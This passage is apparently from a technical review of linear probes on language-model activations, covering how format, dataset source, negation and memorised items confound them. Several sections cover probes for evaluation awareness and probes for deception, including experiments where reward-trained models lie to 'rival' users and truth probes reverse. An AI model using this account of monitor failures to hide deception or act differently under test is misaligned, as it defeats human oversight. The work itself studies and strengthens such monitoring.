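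In Zolfaghari (2026), *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, logistic regression probes distinguished models fine-tuned on correct answers from models fine-tuned on incorrect ones. Their AUROC was nearly perfect on the original questions but close to chance on paraphrases. Memorisation of the questions doesn't seem to explain the drop, since keeping each question on one side of the train-test split lowered the original AUROC by less than 0.02 in every model. The probes also transferred to a different set of questions with hardly any loss in four of the five models. Zolfaghari concludes that the direction depends on the phrasing of the questions, but this is hard to reconcile with the successful transfer, since the new questions had different phrasing too. Fitting a second probe on the paraphrases would at least show whether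 the two kinds of model still separate there.

### Evaluation awareness and the format of benchmarks

Several groups have probed for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. They typically compare benchmark questions with messages from real users. Benchmark questions often have a fixed layout, such as four options labelled A to D, so a probe could succeed by detecting the layout.

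In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) varied context and format separately. The benchmark questions came from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, and the user messages came from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. A language model rewrote suitable user messages as benchmark questions. For tests in a casual format, Devbunova used the opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a benchmark of reasoning about conversations.

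The standard logistic regression probe learned only from benchmark questions and original user messages. A second probe learned from all four groups, so format no longer predicted the label. At layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they classified these shares of prompts as "evaluation":

| Prompts | Format | Intended context | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
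| Benchmark questions | benchmark | evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| MuTual opening lines | casual | evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User messages | casual | deployment | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rewritten user messages | benchmark | deployment | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's results match the format column exactly. When Devbunova rewrote the user messages in a formal academic tone but kept them free-form, the probe classified almost none as evaluation, so tone alone didn't produce the effect.

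This is strong evidence that the probe is sensitive to format, and evidence against item recall as the main cause. The rewritten messages had the same content as messages labelled "deployment" in the standard probe's training data. If item recall were the main cause, the probe would have classified the rewritten versions as "deployment" too.

The additive model shows what this would take in a mean-difference probe. Let evaluation be the positive class and let f be the format vector, at right angles to c. Because format and context agree perfectly in the standard fitting data, d contains 2c + 2f. A fitted user message rewritten as a benchmark question then has an average score of

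2|f|² − 2|c|² − r·D·s²/n

The format part pushes the score towards "evaluation", while the concept and item parts push it towards "deployment". A positive score means format outweighs the other two combined. To measure the item part, a researcher could compare rewritten versions of the messages used to fit the probe with rewritten versions of new messages. If the probe classified the first group as "deployment" much more often, that would show item recall.

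The percentages don't show whether the standard probe also detected context. Among prompts in benchmark format, it classified 98.8% of the real benchmark questions and 94.5% of the rewritten messages as evaluation. Those figures are compatible with any AUROC between 0.05 and 0.99. Nearly all the real questions might have scored higher than the rewritten messages, with most of both groups above the threshold. An AUROC for each format would show how well the probe separated the two groups.

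The rewriting may also have changed the label. A user's question with four answer options attached looks like a test, so a model that represented it as one wouldn't be obviously wrong. The rewriting tool also sometimes filled in the answer, which was unintended. When Devbunova removed these answers, the share of multiple-choice versions that the standard probe classified as evaluation rose from 55–70% to 94–95%.

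The second probe's success is harder to interpret. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) cites it as evidence that training with format and context decorrelated recovers a genuine context signal. Such training removes the average difference in format between the classes, but all the deployment prompts still came from ShareGPT, and none of the evaluation prompts did. The opening lines of MuTual dialogues are ordinary conversation, with little to mark them as a test, so a score of 100% on them suggests the probe detected something else about them. They were also shorter than the other prompts.

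Devbunova tested both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two benchmarks for harmful requests. Neither probe classified any of them as evaluation. These prompts read like ordinary requests, so a model might reasonably treat them as such, but the result doesn't support the idea that the second probe detects tests in general.

Item recall could also have helped the second probe. If the 80/20 split was by row, most rewritten test messages had their originals in the training set, with the same "deployment" label. An error rate well above 7.2% under an item-level split would show that recall had helped.

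*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) instead built its probe from 16 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one presents it as a request for help and the other as part of a test. The paper tested the probe on prompts from four other datasets, so the probe couldn't succeed by recognising the 16 tasks, but it could still respond to words such as "benchmark". The test datasets include real conversations from WildChat and maths questions from GSM8K, which again differ in format as well as context.

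### When the label is the dataset

In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied probes for types of reasoning in Qwen3-14B. They took 250 questions from each of three benchmarks and labelled them by source: LogiQA 2.0 as deductive, ARC-Challenge as inductive and αNLI as abductive (finding the best explanation). At layer 32 of 40, logistic regression probes identified the type with 100% accuracy in five-fold cross-validation.

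A probe for the source dataset also reached 100%, because the two labels divide the questions identically. Sahoo and colleagues then used regression to remove the variation in the activations that was predictable from the source, the number of answer options and the length of the model's response. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for chance, and they concluded that format explained all of the separation.

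That conclusion is too strong. Regressing on the source subtracts nearly all of each dataset's average activation (not quite all, because the regression penalises large coefficients). Since each dataset is also a class, this makes the three class means practically equal. By the theorem of Belrose and colleagues, linear probes then have almost nothing left to use. Probe accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the activations had encoded reasoning type perfectly and format not at all. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that including the source may remove genuine signal, and suggest regressing out only the number of options and the response length.

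Their other tests are only slightly more informative. The probe still separated LogiQA from ARC almost perfectly, and since both have four options, it didn't need the number of options to do so. A classifier given only the number of options reportedly scored 33.3%. This is odd because αNLI is the only dataset with two options, so identifying it and guessing between the other two should give about 67%. The model's written reasoning matched the intended type in 42.5% of cases, so the labels may not describe how the model solved the questions. The researchers measured the match by comparing activations with those for short descriptions of each type, which is a rough method.

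This study can't distinguish reasoning type from source. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes the same problem for truth probes: when truth and the prescribed answer match in the fitting data, only cases where they differ can show which one the probe detects. Differences in topic and layout are the simpler explanation for the Qwen3-14B result, since ARC contains science questions and LogiQA contains logic problems based on a passage. A researcher could test this by comparing several types of reasoning within one dataset.

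The probe got 100% of the test questions right without having seen them, so item recall is a poor explanation unless the benchmarks contain many near-duplicates. A probe that recalled items would do well on reworded versions of its fitting questions but fall to chance on new questions from the same three datasets.

### Queries with misleading words

In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) probed four models for what a user's request would require of an assistant. Three logistic regression probes predicted whether the request needed outside information, whether it needed calculation or other processing, and whether it would change something, such as a booking. The joint score counted a request as correct only if all three predictions were right.

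The researchers also used a language model, GPT-5, to write 220 queries whose wording suggests the wrong answer to one of the three questions. In one example, a report called "Current Stock" lists 44 cables and the user asks how many it lists. The title suggests checking a live inventory, but the number is in the query. The joint accuracies for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and three classifiers that used only the text were:

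| Classifier | Main test, 920 queries | Misleading queries, 220 |
|---|---|---|
| Probes on Llama activations | 94.02% | 60.45% |
| Counts of words and word pairs | 83.26% | 38.64% |
| Counts of words and character sequences | 85.98% | 35.91% |
| Sentence embeddings | 84.13% | 37.27% |

The probes in the other three models scored 58% to 62% on the misleading queries. All four probes therefore scored about 20 points or more above the best text classifier, but well below their own scores on the main test.

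When the wording was meant to suggest the wrong answer, the Llama probes were 73% accurate for outside information, 67% for processing and 97% for changes. A classifier that always followed the misleading cue would score 0%, and guessing would score 50%. The word-count classifiers scored 44% on processing, which suggests that the cues caused some of their errors. The probes evidently depended less on these cues.

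The fall from 94% to 60% could reflect other differences between the two sets of queries as well as sensitivity to misleading words. The 220 queries were new, not rewordings of queries in the main test, and GPT-5 wrote them, whereas GPT-5-mini wrote most of the main test. Going by the published percentages, the Llama probes got at least one answer wrong on 87 of the 220 queries. In 41 of those cases, nearly half, they answered the targeted question correctly but got another one wrong, for which no misleading cue had been planted. The new queries may have been harder or more unusual than those in the main test. Testing each query with and without the misleading phrase would isolate the phrase's effect.

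The evidence indicates that the probes use information the text classifiers miss, but also depend on wording that usually goes with the label. Item recall cannot explain either score, because queries from the same scenario stayed on one side of the split in the main dataset and the misleading queries were new to the probes. A probe that only recognised fitted queries would be right on all three questions about one time in eight. A smaller contribution from recall could be tested by adding misleading phrases to both fitted and unseen queries. If the phrases misled the probes much less often on the fitted queries, the probes would be using recall.

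### Essays from an unfamiliar collection

Changing the source of the data is a harder test than rewording, because topic, language and writing conditions all change together. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, tried to predict language learners' proficiency from their essays. They used 6,049 essays from nine collections in seven languages, with levels from A1 for beginners to C for advanced writers. They tested five kinds of probe, including linear and logistic regression but not a mean-difference probe.

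They measured performance with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the assigned levels and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and penalises large errors more than small ones. Averaged over all probes, models and layers, the results were:

| Classifier | New essays from the same collections | Essays from a collection left out of fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Probes on seven embedding models | 0.587 | 0.379 |
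| Essay length, sentence length and word length | 0.446 | 0.336 |

The probes' lead over three simple measures of length shrank from 0.141 to 0.043. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan attribute the drop to properties of particular collections, such as language, topic, task and rating method.

Their counts of essays at each level show roughly how much collection identity could contribute. About three quarters of the essays in the English collection ICLE500 are at level B2 or above, while nearly all the Italian essays are at level A2 or B1. A classifier that recognised only an essay's collection, and assigned that collection's rounded average level, would have a kappa of about 0.23 on the full dataset. Its kappa on any single collection would be 0, because it would give every essay the same level. Some of the drop therefore comes from the comparison itself, since recognising collections can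 raise kappa only when the test set mixes them.

The labels may also change meaning between collections. Some collections average the scores of several raters, one converts comparisons between essays into levels, and another uses the level of the course the learner attended. Even a perfect measure of proficiency would lose some agreement with the labels when moved from one collection to another. The length-based classifier, which had no access to language-model activations, also lost about a quarter of its kappa.

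A correlated attribute would produce this pattern. The probes did well on new essays from familiar collections, where recall of individual essays would not have helped. To detect item recall, the researchers would have had to reword both the essays used for fitting and new essays from the same collection, then compare the probes' scores on the two sets. Much higher scores on the fitted essays would indicate recall. Leaving out a whole collection removes the advantages of familiar essays and familiar sources together, so the lower score can't show how much each contributed.

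## Changing the input so that the label reverses

Negation can separate a truth probe from one that only recognises the pair Toronto–Canada, which rewording can't do. "The city of Toronto is not in Canada" is false, so a truth probe should score it low, while a probe that only recognises the pair should still score it high.

In the previous section's example with r = 0.5, item recall alone classified 87% of reworded fitted items correctly, an accuracy that a decent truth probe might also reach. If the researcher negates the items instead, the truth probe's accuracy stays at 87% and the recalling probe's accuracy falls to 13%.

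A reversed ranking doesn't prove recall, however, because a correlated attribute that stays the same when "not" is added also produces a reversed ranking. A faulty split can also lower a score below chance without any deliberate reversal, as in Yen's accuracy of 0.244.

Whether a label reverses depends on the concept. Telling a model to lie reverses the answer it should give but doesn't change which statements are true. The same score can therefore be a success for a probe of the model's intended answer and a failure for a probe of truth.

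### Negated statements about cities

Research on truth probes and negation began in 2023, and the results in this section all predate 2025. That year, Levinstein and Herrmann reported that Azaria and Mitchell's probes for detecting true statements failed on statements containing "not". Marks and Tegmark cite this result and add that an unsupervised method by Burns and colleagues had similar problems. Neither method used a mean-difference probe. The failures suggested that the probes had found features that were only correlated with truth in the fitting data.

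Marks and Tegmark inserted "not" into all 1,496 of their city statements and into 354 statements such as "The Spanish word 'uno' means 'floor'". They also compared "x is larger than y" with "x is smaller than y", which keeps the two numbers but reverses the label. For each dataset, they examined the direction from the false activations to the true ones.

In the first version of the paper, which used LLaMA-13B, the lines for affirmative and negated city statements were roughly at right angles at layer 13. The lines for "larger" and "smaller" pointed in nearly opposite directions. So probes fitted on one dataset in either pair did poorly on the other.

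The angle between the affirmative and negated lines changed with depth in LLaMA-13B. At layer 6, true and false city statements were not yet distinguishable. At layer 8, the two lines pointed in opposite directions, and by layer 10 they were at right angles. A later version of the paper describes the same sequence in LLaMA-2-13B, followed by a stage in which the two lines align.

Marks and Tegmark explain this with a correlated attribute, such as close association, that agrees with truth on affirmative statements and disagrees with it on negated ones. On a companion web page, they suggest this attribute might be the relation "is in the country of". A probe fitted only on affirmative statements can't separate the relation from truth, because both give those statements the same labels.

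Let c be the vector for truth and f the vector for the relation, at right angles to each other. With many items, so that the item part is negligible, the two mean-difference directions are

d(affirmative) = 2(c + f)

d(negated) = 2(c − f)

and the cosine between them is

(|c|² − |f|²) / (|c|² + |f|²)

The average score of a negated statement on the affirmative probe, counted as positive when it falls on the correct side, is 2(|c|² − |f|²). Both quantities depend on which feature is stronger:

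| Strength of the relation, \|f\|²/\|c\|² | Cosine between the directions | Affirmative probe on negated statements |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | −0.8 | ranking reversed |
| 1 | 0 | chance |
| 1/9 | 0.8 | ranking correct |

On this account, LLaMA-2-13B first represents something like "these two names belong together", and the truth of the whole sentence becomes the stronger feature only later. A below-chance result at one early layer would not show that the model fails to represent truth in later layers.

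Item recall could also give the two directions a negative cosine. The negated dataset uses the same city-country pairs, and every pair in the true average of one dataset is in the false average of the other. If the activations contained only item vectors, the cosine between the directions would be −r, or −0.9 for two very similar templates. But the classes would then overlap. With D = 100 and 748 statements per class, their means would be only about half a standard deviation apart, and even less here because each city appears once in each class. Marks and Tegmark's plots show clearly separate clusters of true and false city statements along the two directions of greatest variation. This separation requires a feature the statements share, so a correlated attribute is the better explanation.

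### Larger models and mixed fitting data

Marks and Tegmark later compared LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and found that truth probes generalised better in the larger ones. In a comment on *how well do truth probes generalise*, an online report on probes in LLaMA-2-13B-chat, one of the two researchers added that truth probes in the 70-billion-parameter model "often" still worked on negated statements.

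These probes must have been detecting more than how probable a statement is. In the negated Spanish–English dataset, truth has a correlation of −0.89 with the log probability the model assigns to a statement, even more negative than for negated city statements. Probes that Marks and Tegmark fitted on probable and improbable text, with no facts involved, did poorly on negated statements.

The comment suggests that small models represent surface features of a sentence, medium-sized models represent something like "accurate factual recall", and large models represent abstract concepts that may include truth. Factual recall would be hard to distinguish from truth in many experiments. For example, Ravfogel and colleagues used artificial sequences that contain no negation, so their sequences can't separate the two.

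The online report doesn't test transfer between affirmative and negated statements, because it merges the two kinds of city statement into one dataset. It is still somewhat relevant because the probe that generalised best, of about 1,500, was a mean-difference probe.

One remedy is to fit the probe on affirmative and negated statements together. With equal numbers of each, f appears in μ₊ equally often with a plus sign and a minus sign, so it cancels and d = 2c. The first version of Marks and Tegmark's paper reported that this improved generalisation to other datasets. But the later comment reports that in LLaMA-2-13B, adding negated statements helped on other negated statements and usually made transfer to affirmative ones slightly worse.

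The algebra predicts that loss. On affirmative statements about Spanish words, an association feature still agrees with truth, so a probe that contains f performs better on them. Mixed fitting removes this advantage. A small drop on affirmative statements may therefore result from the probe depending less on association.

Bürger and colleagues described the same structure in *Truth is universal* (2024). According to *The Truth Was Never Gone*, they found that a direction learned from affirmative statements alone mixes a general truth direction with one that changes sign under negation. Adding negated statements to the fitting data separates the two. In the notation above, the sum of the affirmative and negated directions is 4c, the general part, and their difference is 4f, the part that changes sign.

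For city statements, the part that changes sign has the same label as whether the city is in the named country, so we can't tell from these data whether the model represents a relation between places or a second kind of truth. The distinction matters for predicting what the probe will do with a third kind of sentence, such as a question or a conditional, but not for building a probe that only needs to work with and without "not".

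### Preferences under an evil persona

Negation changes the wording of the item. Changing the context can also reverse the label while the item's wording stays the same. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) does this with a model's preferences between tasks.

Researchers repeatedly had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose which of two tasks to do. From these choices they calculated a utility for each task, a number measuring how strongly the model favours it. They then fitted a ridge regression probe, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights, to predict utilities from the activation at the end of the task prompt. They fitted it on 4,000 tasks with no persona prompt, so the utilities were those of the model's default persona, the Assistant.

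The probe predicted the utilities of new tasks with a correlation of 0.867 in Gemma and 0.943 in Qwen. When the researchers left out a whole topic, such as coding or fiction, the correlations were 0.834 and 0.872. Recall of individual tasks can't explain these results, but a correlated attribute such as harmfulness could.

The next test used 500 harmful tasks, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic. The researchers wrote a reply to each task into the conversation and read the probe at the end of the reply. They did this once with the Assistant and once after a prompt that gave the model an evil persona. As a baseline, they fitted a second linear probe to the output of a text encoder, a separate model that turns text into vectors, and gave it the same conversations. The average score for harmful tasks minus the average for harmless ones was:

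| Probe fitted on | Assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Text-encoder vectors | −3.23 | −1.01 |

This counts against item recall because the tasks and replies were identical under both personas. A probe that had stored a low score for a particular harmful task would still give it a low score when the persona changed. The persona prompt might alter the activations enough to weaken the match (a lower r in the additive model), but that can only shrink the gap toward zero, not reverse its sign.

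About 400 of the 4,000 tasks used to fit the probe came from the same collection as the harmful test tasks. If any tasks appeared in both sets, recall would have pushed their scores towards the Assistant's ranking, so the reversal would have occurred despite this. The same reasoning applies to harmfulness and any other fixed property of the task.

The label reversed only in Gemma, and only when the probe read the end of the reply. When the probe read the end of the user's message in Gemma, or either position in Qwen, the gap narrowed without changing sign. Fading recall or a fixed attribute could also narrow the gap, so these smaller changes don't distinguish between the explanations.

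Better evidence comes from new tasks, where the evil persona's utilities had a correlation of −0.146 with the Assistant's. A probe that could only reproduce the Assistant's utilities would therefore have correlated negatively with the evil persona's. When the Assistant-trained probe read activations produced under the evil persona, its correlation with that persona's utilities was +0.243. This is a weak prediction, but it has the opposite sign from what a fixed description of the tasks would give.

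A smaller change of context gave clearer results in both models. Gilg and colleagues wrote a ten-sentence biography and changed only the last sentence, for example from being fascinated by TED talks on AI to finding them painfully dull. They compared the probe's scores for 50 tasks under both versions. The score for the task that matched the changed sentence changed the most in 36 of 40 comparisons in Gemma and 26 of 28 in Qwen. Both versions mention the same subject, so a probe that responded only to the overlap between the biography and the task would have shown little difference.

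These tests don't rule out that the probe detects some other attribute that changes along with the preference. For example, a harmful reply is also more expected under an evil persona, so a probe that detected how well a reply fits its context might reverse too. The text encoder provides a partial check because it also reads the persona prompt. It did not reverse on harmful tasks, and this failure is more informative because it did reverse on true and false statements when the prompt told the model to lie. That reversal also means that the wording of the conversation is sometimes enough to produce one.

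The comparison between true and false statements also shows that the probe's measured performance depends on the label. In Gemma, the Assistant-trained probe scored true statements 1.9 standard deviations higher than false ones. When the persona was a compulsive liar, it scored true statements 1.84 standard deviations lower. If the scores were normally distributed, the corresponding AUROCs would be about 0.91 and 0.10. The probe works as a measure of what the persona favours in both cases, but it fails as a truth detector in the second, because changing the persona does not change which statements are true.

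### When truth and the prescribed answer coincide

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (September 2026) studies this problem in a controlled experiment. The prompt states a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model is supposed to tell an ally the truth and give a rival the opposite value. It answers with one of two letters, and the prompt assigns new letters to the values on every trial, so a probe can't succeed by detecting which letter comes next.

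Each trial has a true bit and a prescribed answer:

| User | True bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

On ally trials, the truth label and the prescribed-answer label are identical, so a researcher who fits a truth probe there has also fitted a probe for the prescribed answer. The study's term for this is *perfect aliasing*. Held-out ally trials can't expose the ambiguity because the labels are identical on those too.

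In one experiment, reinforcement learning had trained Gemma-2-9B to play the game, and the model lied on every rival trial. A logistic regression probe fitted on ally trials had an AUROC for truth of 0.006 on new rival trials at the final layer, averaged over three training runs. A probe fitted on ally and rival trials together had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations. The results for some of the other models were similar, but not for all:

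| Model | Lies to rivals | Truth AUROC, fitted on ally trials | Truth AUROC, fitted on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, trained by reward | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained by reward | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained by reward | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed to deceive | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, another training run | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
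| Mistral-7B, trained by reward | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The last two models gave every rival the same answer whatever the bit was, so they were wrong about half the time. Their probes didn't reverse, although the fitting labels were just as ambiguous. With perfect aliasing, a researcher can't determine from the data which of two things a probe detects, and in these two models the probes happened to detect something closer to truth.

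An AUROC as close to 0 as 0.006 means that the signal is intact but reversed, so the activations still contained information about the bit. The score alone doesn't show that training had taught Gemma to hide the truth or stop representing it.

Item recall can't explain the low figure either. Replacing "ally" with "rival" in a trial doesn't change the true bit, so a probe that recognised the matching ally trial would repeat that trial's truth label and be right. The replacement reverses only the prescribed answer, so the score is probably based on that answer or something close to it, such as the answer the model is about to give.

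### Why the two AUROCs sum to one

The same ally-fitted probe can be scored for truth or for the prescribed answer, and on rival trials the two AUROCs always add up to 1. Because the fitting labels are identical, both probes have the same weights and give every trial the same score. Let A be the AUROC for truth on rival trials:

A = P(a trial with true bit 1 scores above a trial with true bit 0)

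On rival trials, a true bit of 1 means a prescribed answer of 0, and the reverse. The AUROC for the prescribed answer is therefore

P(a trial with true bit 0 scores above a trial with true bit 1) = 1 − A

with ties counted as half in both cases. So the probe that scores 0.006 for truth scores 0.994 for the prescribed answer. The study checked the sum at 751 combinations of model and layer and found no deviation beyond rounding error. This is a check on the code and not evidence about the models, because the result follows from the labels alone.

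For a mean-difference probe, the earlier algebra still applies, with the prescribed answer in place of "is in the country of" and rival trials in place of negated statements. The probe ranks rival trials correctly if truth is the stronger feature and in reverse if the prescribed answer is stronger. In the models whose probes reversed, the ally-fitted probe ranked rival trials perfectly by truth at some earlier layer and reversed only at a later one. Marks and Tegmark saw the opposite order, so reading a deeper layer would have helped with negated cities in LLaMA-2-13B but made the ranking worse here.

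In ordinary deception datasets, two labels rarely coincide on every example, but they can come close. Researchers often fit a deception probe on responses to honest and deceptive instructions, in equal numbers, and use the instruction as the label. That label agrees with whether the model actually lied at a rate of

½ × [(1 − rate of lying under the honest instruction) + rate of lying under the deceptive instruction]

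Suppose a model lies 5% of the time when instructed to be honest and 85% of the time when instructed to lie. If the dataset has equal numbers of each instruction, labelling examples by instruction gives the same label as labelling them by whether the model lied in 90% of cases. Only the remaining 10% can show whether the probe detects lying or the instruction to lie.

### What fitting on both contexts adds

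A perfect score on both ally and rival trials is stronger evidence than a perfect score on either alone. The true bit equals the prescribed answer when the user is an ally and the opposite answer when the user is a rival, so it is the exclusive-or of the prescribed answer and the user's role. No linear probe can compute an exclusive-or from two features that are simply added together.

Suppose a probe's score is one number for the answer plus another for the role. The probe has to score (answer 1, ally) and (answer 0, rival) trials above its threshold, and (answer 0, ally) and (answer 1, rival) trials below it. But the first two scores have the same sum as the last two, because each sum includes both answers and both roles once. The first two therefore can't both be above the threshold while the last two are both below it.

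The activations must therefore contain more than separate marks for the answer and the role. The same applies to city statements, where a linear probe can't combine "these names belong together" with "this sentence contains 'not'" to get truth. But a probe trained only on negated statements could succeed by reversing the sign of the association, so a good score from it would show little. When a transformation reverses the label, the second probe should be trained on both versions.

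The extra content can be a small dependence of one feature on another rather than a separate feature for truth. Suppose the model represents the prescribed answer along a vector p for allies and a slightly different vector q for rivals, each of length 1, with a cosine of 0.9 between them. A mean-difference probe fitted on equal numbers of all four kinds of trial then has the direction p − q. Trials with a true bit of 1 all score +0.1 and those with a true bit of 0 all score −0.1, for allies and rivals alike. Without noise the AUROC is therefore 1, even if the model does nothing with the difference between p and q.

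The comparison between 0.006 and 1.000 has other limits:

- The mixed probe learned from about 700 trials and the ally-fitted one from about 350. The study didn't compare them with equal amounts of data, so the gain from separating the labels is unknown.
- The mixed probe needs labelled examples of deception, which the developer of a monitor may not have for a model that nobody has caught lying.
- The prompt states the bit, so the probe might be reading a copy of the prompt. It reached 1.000 by layer 4.

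To address the copying problem, the study used a version in which the model has to infer the bit. In one prompt, queue P holds 74 items, queue Q holds 21, and the bit is 1 if P holds fewer than Q. Other prompts swap the quantities or reverse the rule, so neither the quantities nor the rule alone can predict the bit. In a Gemma-2-9B model instructed to deceive, the mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000. Copying does not easily explain that delay. An ally-fitted probe fell below chance again at layer 40, with an AUROC of 0.374, but that model lied on only 54.5% of rival trials. The near-perfect reversal in models that always lie has so far appeared only where the prompt states the bit.

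### Refitted and frozen probes

Researchers comparing several prompts or models can fit a new probe for each or reuse one fitted elsewhere. In the previous section's paraphrase tests, a second probe helped show whether the classes still separate. But when labels coincide, refitting adds a problem, because each new probe may track a different label.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* compared 14 versions of the instruction to deceive rivals on the same Llama-3.1-8B model. A single probe, fitted on the ally trials of a fifteenth version and then frozen, had truth AUROCs between 0.875 and 1.000 on the rival trials of all 14. New probes, fitted on each version's own ally trials, scored between 0.080 and 1.000 on the same rival trials, so their low scores don't show that some instructions reversed the model's representation of truth.

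For one version, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986 on the same trials. Both had been 100% accurate on held-out ally trials, so they looked equally good under the usual validation. The model's weights and the test activations were the same for both probes, so the difference must come from the directions that the two fits happened to produce.

Freezing a probe isn't always better than refitting it. When the study froze mixed probes fitted on stated bits and tested them on inferred bits, one fell to 0.282, while a new probe reached 1.000 by layer 24. The truth information was present, but along a different direction. Reporting both frozen and refitted results at least lets readers see when the result depends on that choice, which they can't tell from the refitted 0.080 or the frozen 0.282 alone.

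### Separating recall from a correlated attribute

When a ranking does reverse, the researcher can use unseen items to check whether item recall contributed. They make two new versions of every fitted and unseen item, one that keeps the label and one that reverses it, and compare the average scores of the four groups. As before, a score counts as positive when it falls on the correct side. Both classes get equal weight so that the transformation marker cancels out.

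Write C for the concept part of the score (2|c|²), I for the item part (r·D·s²/n) and A for a correlated attribute (2ρ²|f|²). In the additive model, the averages for invented values of C = 2, I = 2 and A = 3 would be:

| | Label kept | Label reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted items | C + I + A = 7 | C − I − A = −3 |
| Unseen items | C + A = 5 | C − A = −1 |

The concept and attribute parts come from the second row, where half the sum of 5 and −1 is 2 and half their difference is 3. The item part is the difference between the rows, which is 7 − 5 = 2 with the label kept and −1 − (−3) = 2 with the label reversed. If these two estimates differ by more than chance would explain, the additive model is wrong, perhaps because negation changes the item vector more than rewording does.

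In this example the probe fails on reversed inputs mostly because of the attribute. Fitting the probe on more items would reduce I but leave the average for unseen reversed inputs at −1. If C were 2, I were 5 and A were 0, the fitted items would have the same averages of 7 and −3, but both unseen averages would be 2, and fitting on more items would solve the problem. Testing only the fitted items therefore doesn't show whether more items would help.

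Marks and Tegmark's transfer test combines the two rows. They fitted each probe on 80% of one dataset and tested it on other datasets in full, so about 1,197 of the 1,496 negated city statements were negations of statements used for fitting. Separate results for the other 299 would show how much recall contributed, which was probably little. With D = 100, r = 0.5 and no concept or attribute in the activations, recall from about 600 items per class would lower accuracy on the negations of fitted statements only to about 44%.

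Testing on unseen items still can't distinguish a correlated attribute from associations stored in the language model. That requires facts the model can't have stored, such as the bit in the secret-bit game, which is drawn at random and appears only in the prompt. The version with inferred bits also allows a test on new wording. A mixed probe fitted on two of its four templates and then frozen recovered the bit on the other two with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.98 from layer 28 onwards. Recognising the fitted prompts or using a stored fact about queue P couldn't have produced this result, although all four templates require the same kind of comparison between two quantities.

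## Building a probe in which item identity cancels

An item's vector affects the mean-difference direction when it goes into only one of the two averages. A researcher can prevent this by writing a true and a false version of every item. The item's vector then enters μ₊ and μ₋ equally, and the subtraction removes it. The two versions also have different transformation markers, which the researcher has to balance separately.

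### Four statements about two cities

Write m_aff for the marker of an affirmative sentence and m_neg for the marker of a negated one. In the additive model, without noise, four statements about Toronto (T) and Chicago (C) have these activations:

| Statement | Label | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| "The city of Toronto is in Canada." | true | c + u_T + m_aff |
| "The city of Toronto is not in Canada." | false | −c + u_T + m_neg |
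| "The city of Chicago is in Canada." | false | −c + u_C + m_aff |
| "The city of Chicago is not in Canada." | true | c + u_C + m_neg |

The direction depends on which of them the researcher uses:

| Fitting data | Direction d |
|---|---|
| Both affirmative statements | 2c + (u_T − u_C) |
| Both statements about Toronto | 2c + (m_aff − m_neg) |
| All four statements | 2c |

The two Toronto statements form a paired design, so the item vector cancels exactly, even with a single item. But every true statement is affirmative and every false one contains "not". If the markers for affirmation and negation are further apart than 2|c|, the distance between true and false, the probe will on average classify "The city of Chicago is in Canada" as true. Adding more true statements and their negations doesn't help.

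Using all four statements gives a crossed design, in which each marker occurs equally often with each label. Any fixed property of a pair cancels along with u, including how closely the two names are associated and whether the model has stored the pair. This is why fitting on both affirmative and negated statements removed the association feature in the previous section.

Real versions of an item share only part of their item vector. If the correlation between versions is r, the shared part cancels and the part specific to each wording doesn't. The squared length of the leftover therefore falls from 2D·s²/n to 2(1 − r)·D·s²/n, where n is the number of rows per class. A new rewording contains none of those wording-specific parts, so it scores like an unseen item. With D = 100, r = 0.5 and s² = |c|² = 1, accuracy is approximately:

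| Rows per class | Unpaired, seen item reworded | Unpaired, seen item reversed | Unpaired, unseen item | Crossed, any new input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 92% | 27% | 66% | 70% |
| 50 | 86% | 64% | 76% | 79% |
| 200 | 84% | 78% | 81% | 83% |

The gain on unseen items is small. The larger benefit is that accuracy is the same for seen and unseen items, and for kept and reversed labels.

### What an interaction leaves behind

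Negation may not change every pair's activation in the same way. Let g be the part of an activation that depends on the particular combination of pair and sentence form. The crossed design then gives

d = 2c + ½[(g_T,aff − g_T,neg) − (g_C,aff − g_C,neg)]

The terms in square brackets compare the effect of negation on the two pairs. Accidental differences shrink as the researcher adds items. But if negation consistently affects matching pairs differently from mismatched pairs, that difference stays in d however many items there are.

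The truth of these statements depends on both whether the pair matches and whether the sentence contains "not". Another feature, such as how likely a reader is to object to the sentence, could depend on the same combination. It would then agree with the truth label in all four rows, so separating the two would require a different kind of sentence rather than more balancing.

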